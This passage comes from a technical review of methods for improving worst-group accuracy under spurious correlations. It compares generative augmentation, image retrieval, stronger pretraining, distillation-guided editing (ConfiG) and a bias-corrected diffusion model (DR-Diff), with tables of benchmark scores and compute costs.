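5. Combine the clusters with the class labels to form groups, then run Group DRO. The same inferred groups guide the choice of when to stop training.

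Yang, Liu and colleagues report that Concept DRO beat SSA given 5% of the validation labels by 1.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA. If they used the SSA scores in the table above, Concept DRO's worst-group accuracy was 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA. Combining their reported differences from CnC with CnC's published scores gives the same two figures.

Concept DRO is a useful comparison for generative augmentation because both can start from Stable Diffusion and the names of the attributes. With 20,000 images from plain Stable Diffusion, Basu and colleagues' classifier reached 74.6% on Waterbirds and 76.4% on CelebA. Concept DRO used 100 generated images per dataset and scored 12 to 14 points higher. The two teams' training procedures differed in other ways, but Concept DRO also needs simpler images. It can use pictures of a single concept, such as bamboo, while augmentation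 needs the right bird on the right background, and Stable Diffusion often put water in its "waterbird on land" images.

### Scores sorted by group information

The table sorts methods by how much group information they use, from least to most. Group information includes attributes named in prompts, the minority images from which DDB learned its tokens, and validation labels used only to choose settings. An asterisk marks methods that train on generated images. The first score in each cell comes from the method's developers or from a later paper's list of published scores. Scores in parentheses are reruns, which come from Basu and colleagues for FFR, Yadav and colleagues for DDB, and Idrissi and colleagues or the SpuCo or SubpopBench benchmarks for the other methods. MetaShift refers to the shelf test.

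| Method | Group information | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| uLA | none | 86.1 | 86.5 | – |
| NeuronTune | none | 92.2 | 83.1 | – |
| DISC | none | 88.7 | – | 73.5 |
| SAGE* | none stated, but settings may reflect test scores | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| Concept DRO | attribute named in prompts | about 88.8 | about 88.0 | – |
| PG-DRO, few labels | 5% of validation labels | 89.2 | 89.4 | – |
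| ERM, tuned | validation labels, for settings | (69.1–85.5) | (62.6–79.7) | – |
| JTT | validation labels, for settings | 86.7 (72.0–85.6) | 81.1 (70.0–81.5) | 64.6 |
| DaC | validation labels, for settings | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| FFR* | attribute named in prompts; validation labels, for settings | (69.5) | (68.9) | – |
| DDB* | minority images for tokens; validation labels, for settings | 93.0 (88.4) | 85.8 | 81.2 (78.2) |
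| PG-DRO | all validation labels | 91.0 | 90.0 | – |
| DFR | validation labels, for refitting | 92.9 (90.6–91.0) | 88.3 (89.1–90.4) | 72.8 |
| Oversampling | training and validation labels | 88.0 (77.7–88.1) | 83.3 (84.3–88.6) | – |
| Group DRO | training and validation labels | 91.4 (78.6–87.1) | 88.9 (86.9–89.4) | 66.0 |
| Clustered DreamBooth* | training labels, for the generators | 88.1 | 84.1 | – |
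| GRSSL* | group weights in training; backgrounds in prompts | 92.5 | – | 81.7 |
| ASPIRE with Group DRO* | training and validation labels | 92.8 | 90.1 | – |

Among methods that use no group labels, the best published generative score is 2.7 points below the best real-image score on Waterbirds and 0.8 points below it on CelebA. Among methods that use group labels for the validation data, the best generative score is 0.1 points higher on Waterbirds but 4.2 points lower on CelebA. Among those that use group labels for the training data, it is higher on both, by 1.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA. Sampling error could explain all six differences, so none is clear evidence for either type of method.

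The ASPIRE scores may also be too high, because Ghosh and colleagues may have averaged accuracy over the two minority groups. NeuronTune benefits from the balanced backgrounds in Waterbirds' validation set, which SAGE does not use.

On MetaShift, generation beats the best real-image method at every level of label access, by 2.9 to 15.7 points. The size of the lead depends heavily on which baselines researchers have tested, and PG-DRO, uLA and NeuronTune have no listed MetaShift scores.

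Group DRO's low rerun scores on Waterbirds are probably due to too little tuning. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) searched over the adjustment for group size as well as the learning rate and weight decay, and measured 90.6%. This result and Ghosal and Li's 90.7% suggest that a Group DRO baseline of 79% or even 87% is too low for a fair comparison.

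Izmailov and colleagues also tested why Group DRO works. When they refitted the last layer of each network on balanced validation images, the ERM network reached 91.1% on Waterbirds and the Group DRO network 90.0%. So Group DRO had mainly improved how the last layer weighted the features, not the features themselves. If generated images teach a network better features, it should stay ahead of an ERM network in the same test, with both last layers refitted on the same real images.

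### Stronger pretrained networks

Almost all the scores above come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Stable Diffusion was trained on far more images, so a method that uses it may do better only because it draws on more data. A fair comparison should therefore also start the baselines from a stronger pretrained network.

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, varying the architecture and pretraining, and refitted each with DFR. ImageNet-22k is a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network than ResNet-50. The table gives WGA on Waterbirds.

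| Network | Pretraining | Features trained on Waterbirds? | WGA after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | no | 88.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | yes | 92.9 |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k | no | 94.0 |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k | yes | 94.3 |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | yes | 97.2 |

The best network misclassified about 18 of the 642 test images in a waterbird group, compared with 45 for DDB, a difference well beyond sampling error. On CelebA, ConvNeXt Large reached 92.2%, 3.9 points above DFR's published score with ResNet-50. That gap amounts to seven photographs of blond men and, on its own, could be due to chance. But across the models on both datasets, higher average accuracy before refitting went with higher WGA afterwards.

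Stronger pretraining alone did not produce high worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where no network exceeded 51% before last-layer refitting. The features contained the information needed to recognize blond men, but ERM's last layer still relied on gender. On Waterbirds, ConvNeXt Large reached 88.9% before refitting, close to SAGE's 89.5%.

These results reflect the choice of Waterbirds as much as the networks. ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so the pretrained network had already learned to recognize them from labeled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. On CelebA, a ConvNeXt that had not been trained on the dataset's images reached 88.3% after DFR, compared with 73.1% for a ResNet-50 in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments.

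A generative method could also start from ConvNeXt, and FFR did improve a vision transformer on CelebA-HQ, but with a network this good, there is little left to gain on Waterbirds. There is much more room for improvement on FMoW, where the task is to classify land use in satellite photographs from different regions. A smaller ConvNeXt with DFR reached 50.6% accuracy in the worst region, compared with 47.6% for the best earlier result. Part of that gain comes from adapting to change over time, because the validation images used for refitting come from the same years as the test images, which are newer than the training images.

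### Retrieving real images instead of generating them

One can also search the generator's training data directly for images to train on. Burg et al. (2023), in *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation*, found that fine-tuning diffusion models on the target data produced better training images than prompting alone, but images found by a simple nearest-neighbor search of the generator's pretraining data were better than either.

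Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison on five tasks in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and retrieved others from its training data, LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images. They retrieved images by searching the captions for class names or by using CLIP to find images similar to a text description. From each set, they kept the 30% of images in each class that best matched the class name, then fine-tuned a CLIP network on them.

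Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on every task. The difference was largest for classifying aircraft by model. There, accuracy with a refitted linear classifier was 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved images. It took 500,000 generated images to match the accuracy from 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the network worse.

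To find out why, Geng and colleagues added some noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion restore them, which kept the original content but introduced the generator's small flaws. Accuracy on aircraft fell even when the noise was weak, so these flaws matter. Errors in content matter too, because moderately altered photographs still worked much better than fully generated images, which often showed aircraft with the wrong engines or wheels.

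Both studies measured ordinary accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, and Geng and colleagues left robustness and fairness to future work. A rare group may be harder to retrieve than a common class. Their search of the whole collection produced only 139,000 aircraft images after filtering, and far fewer captions are likely to describe a particular seabird in a bamboo forest. Geng and colleagues suggest that generators may be most useful for combinations that are rare or absent in the generator's training data, and the rare groups in these benchmarks are also rare combinations.

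The number of images needed can be small. ASPIRE added 240 images to Waterbirds and 1,387 images of blond men to CelebA. A web collection should contain plenty of photographs of blond men, so retrieval might have worked in place of generation. It might also have worked for drawing styles, since retrieved images beat generated ones on Office-Home in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

Generated images are more likely to beat retrieved ones in medical imaging. Geng and colleagues cite a study that fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on real medical images. A classifier trained on the images it generated beat one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. Retrieval is also impossible when the generator's training data are private.

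Newer generators do not necessarily produce better training images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's output and tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same generator.

| Source of training images | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on images from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
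| Stable Diffusion XL | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.2 | 77.6 |
| FLUX-dev | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The high scores in the last column rule out a simple failure to train. The classes seem easier to tell apart in the generated images than in real photographs, so the network learns too little about difficult cases. This test used no real training images, so it overstates the problem for methods that use them. GRSSL, which uses a FLUX model, also keeps the real bird and generates only its background.

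The shortcut that Qraitem and colleagues describe remains with newer generators. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that networks can still easily distinguish real images from images made by state-of-the-art generators.

Some results favor generation. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025), networks trained on generated images beat networks trained on real ones by up to 15% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which test recognition in unfamiliar styles such as drawings. The method also needed millions fewer generated images than earlier methods. But the generator was probably trained on many drawings, while ImageNet consists mainly of photographs, so a network trained on retrieved drawings would be a fairer baseline.

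### Images on which a teacher and a student disagree

A large pretrained model can also supply outside knowledge directly, as the teacher in knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the teacher's predicted probabilities. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) generate images on which the teacher's and student's predictions differ.

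Whole groups were removed from the training data for CelebA-HQ and SpuCo Birds. In CelebA-HQ, the task is to recognize gender, and the 500 training images show only young blond women and older men without blond hair. In SpuCo Birds, waterbirds appear only on water and landbirds only on land. The predictions of a student model trained on the CelebA-HQ images differed from its teacher's on 2,351 test images, and 96% of those images belonged to groups missing from training. Comparing the two models' predictions can therefore reveal missing groups without anyone having to name them.

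Their method, ConfiG, edits a real image towards another class and then adjusts the result to minimize

f_y² + (1 − t_y)²,

where f_y and t_y are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the new class y. If the teacher gives it 0.95 and the student 0.90, the loss is 0.81. If the student's probability falls to 0.20, the loss is 0.04. The first term favors images that fool the student, and the second keeps the class recognizable to the teacher.

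The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA). The teacher is a large CLIP model that classifies images from text descriptions, without training on either dataset. Diff-Mix, another diffusion method, edits images from one class into another. MixUp blends pairs of training images, and was combined here with stronger cropping and flipping.

| Student's training images | CelebA-HQ | SpuCo Birds |
|---|---|---|
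| Real | 53.4 | 13.0 |
| Real, with MixUp | 74.4 | 37.2 |
| Real and Diff-Mix | 70.6 | 32.1 |
| Real and edited to another class, without the loss above | 87.0 | 33.2 |
| Real and ConfiG | 88.2 | 39.5 |
| Real and ConfiG, with MixUp | 90.0 | 51.6 |
| *Teacher, no training on the dataset* | 91.9 | 93.8 |

This is one of the better controlled results in favor of generation, because Popp and colleagues used the same teacher for every student and gave the competing generative methods about the same computing budget. Adding ConfiG images to the training data of the MixUp student raised worst-group accuracy by about 16 points on CelebA-HQ and 14 on SpuCo Birds. On CelebA-HQ, almost all of ConfiG's gain came from editing the class, and little came from the search for disagreement. On SpuCo Birds, MixUp alone did almost as well as ConfiG alone.

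ConfiG is useful only when the final model must be small, because the teacher is more accurate than the student. Even then, the teacher could label retrieved photographs instead of generated images, since distillation needs no human labels. This would be a natural baseline, but the six competing augmentation methods all used diffusion models.

Popp and colleagues also changed the labels that the teacher, CLIP, chose from on SpuCo Birds. CLIP did poorly with "waterbird" and "landbird", which name the background as well as the bird, so they had it choose among individual species and then grouped the species into the two classes.

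### Correcting the generator's own bias

ConfiG searches for useful images without changing the generator, whereas Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026) change the generator itself in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*. A diffusion model whose training images of waterbirds mostly show them on water may draw them badly on land.

Diffusion models learn to predict the noise ε in a corrupted example. The new method, DR-Diff, starts from a trained model with prediction ε_base and fine-tunes it towards the target

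ε_base + η w (ε − ε_base), with w = P(class) / P(class | attribute).

The weight w is large for rare combinations, so the model corrects its errors on them more strongly. Sakurai and Yamanishi prove that a sufficiently exact update cannot increase the error on data in which class and attribute are independent, if ηw is below 2. They set η to 1, so they capped the weights at 1.9.

On the Waterbirds dataset, capping w at 1.9 would remove most of the extra weight given to images of waterbirds on land. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images but only 1.6% of those with land backgrounds, so w for a waterbird on land would otherwise be about 14.7. A smaller η would allow larger weights but slow the corrections for common combinations.

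Sakurai and Yamanishi did not test DR-Diff on images. One of their two real datasets, LSAC, is a table of law students' grades and demographic data, used to predict who passes the bar exam. The other, Jigsaw, contains online comments, each converted to 768 numbers, to be classified as toxic or not. The generator produced new examples based on ones the original classifier had misclassified.

The main measure was the gap in false positive rates between white and other students on LSAC, and between comments that do and do not mention Black people on Jigsaw. The table also includes worst-group accuracy (WGA), calculated from the reported true and false positive rates.

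| Method | LSAC: gap | LSAC: WGA | Jigsaw: gap | Jigsaw: WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1 | 10.3 | 8.2 | 42.6 |
| Duplicating misclassified examples | 30.5 | 36.2 | 11.9 | 49.2 |
| Reweighting | 14.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 24.7 |
| DR-Diff | 43.7 | 25.1 | 4.6 | 40.3 |

Reweighting narrowed the gap most, but on LSAC it did so by predicting that almost every non-white student would pass, including 99% of those who failed. DR-Diff avoided this and lost the least overall accuracy on LSAC, but duplicating the misclassified examples gave higher worst-group accuracy than DR-Diff, by 11.1 points on LSAC and 8.9 on Jigsaw. Each result comes from a single run.

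The experiment also has no classifier trained on examples from the uncorrected generator, so it doesn't isolate the effect of DR-Diff's correction. DR-Diff's clearest advantage is its shorter training. On artificial data, it took 40 additional epochs to reach about the same accuracy as a weighted diffusion model trained from scratch for 100 to 200 epochs.

### Computing and labeling costs

The papers measure computation in different ways, but methods that use only real images usually need much less of it. On CelebA, HSFM takes minutes once the ERM network is trained, while DDB takes hours to generate and check its images and Clustered DreamBooth needs dozens of fine-tuned generators. Generative methods also differ among themselves, with one ConfiG image taking about as much computation as 28 Diff-Mix images.

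Large recent generators can take much more compute. The experiments in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* used about 1,075 A100 GPU-hours to re-create 10,400 photographs with several generators.

At five seconds per image, a person would need about 226 hours to label CelebA's whole training set for Group DRO, much longer than a few hours of image generation. Labeling only the 988 CelebA images that PG-DRO used would take about 80 minutes, and labeling the 60 or so it used on Waterbirds would take about five minutes.
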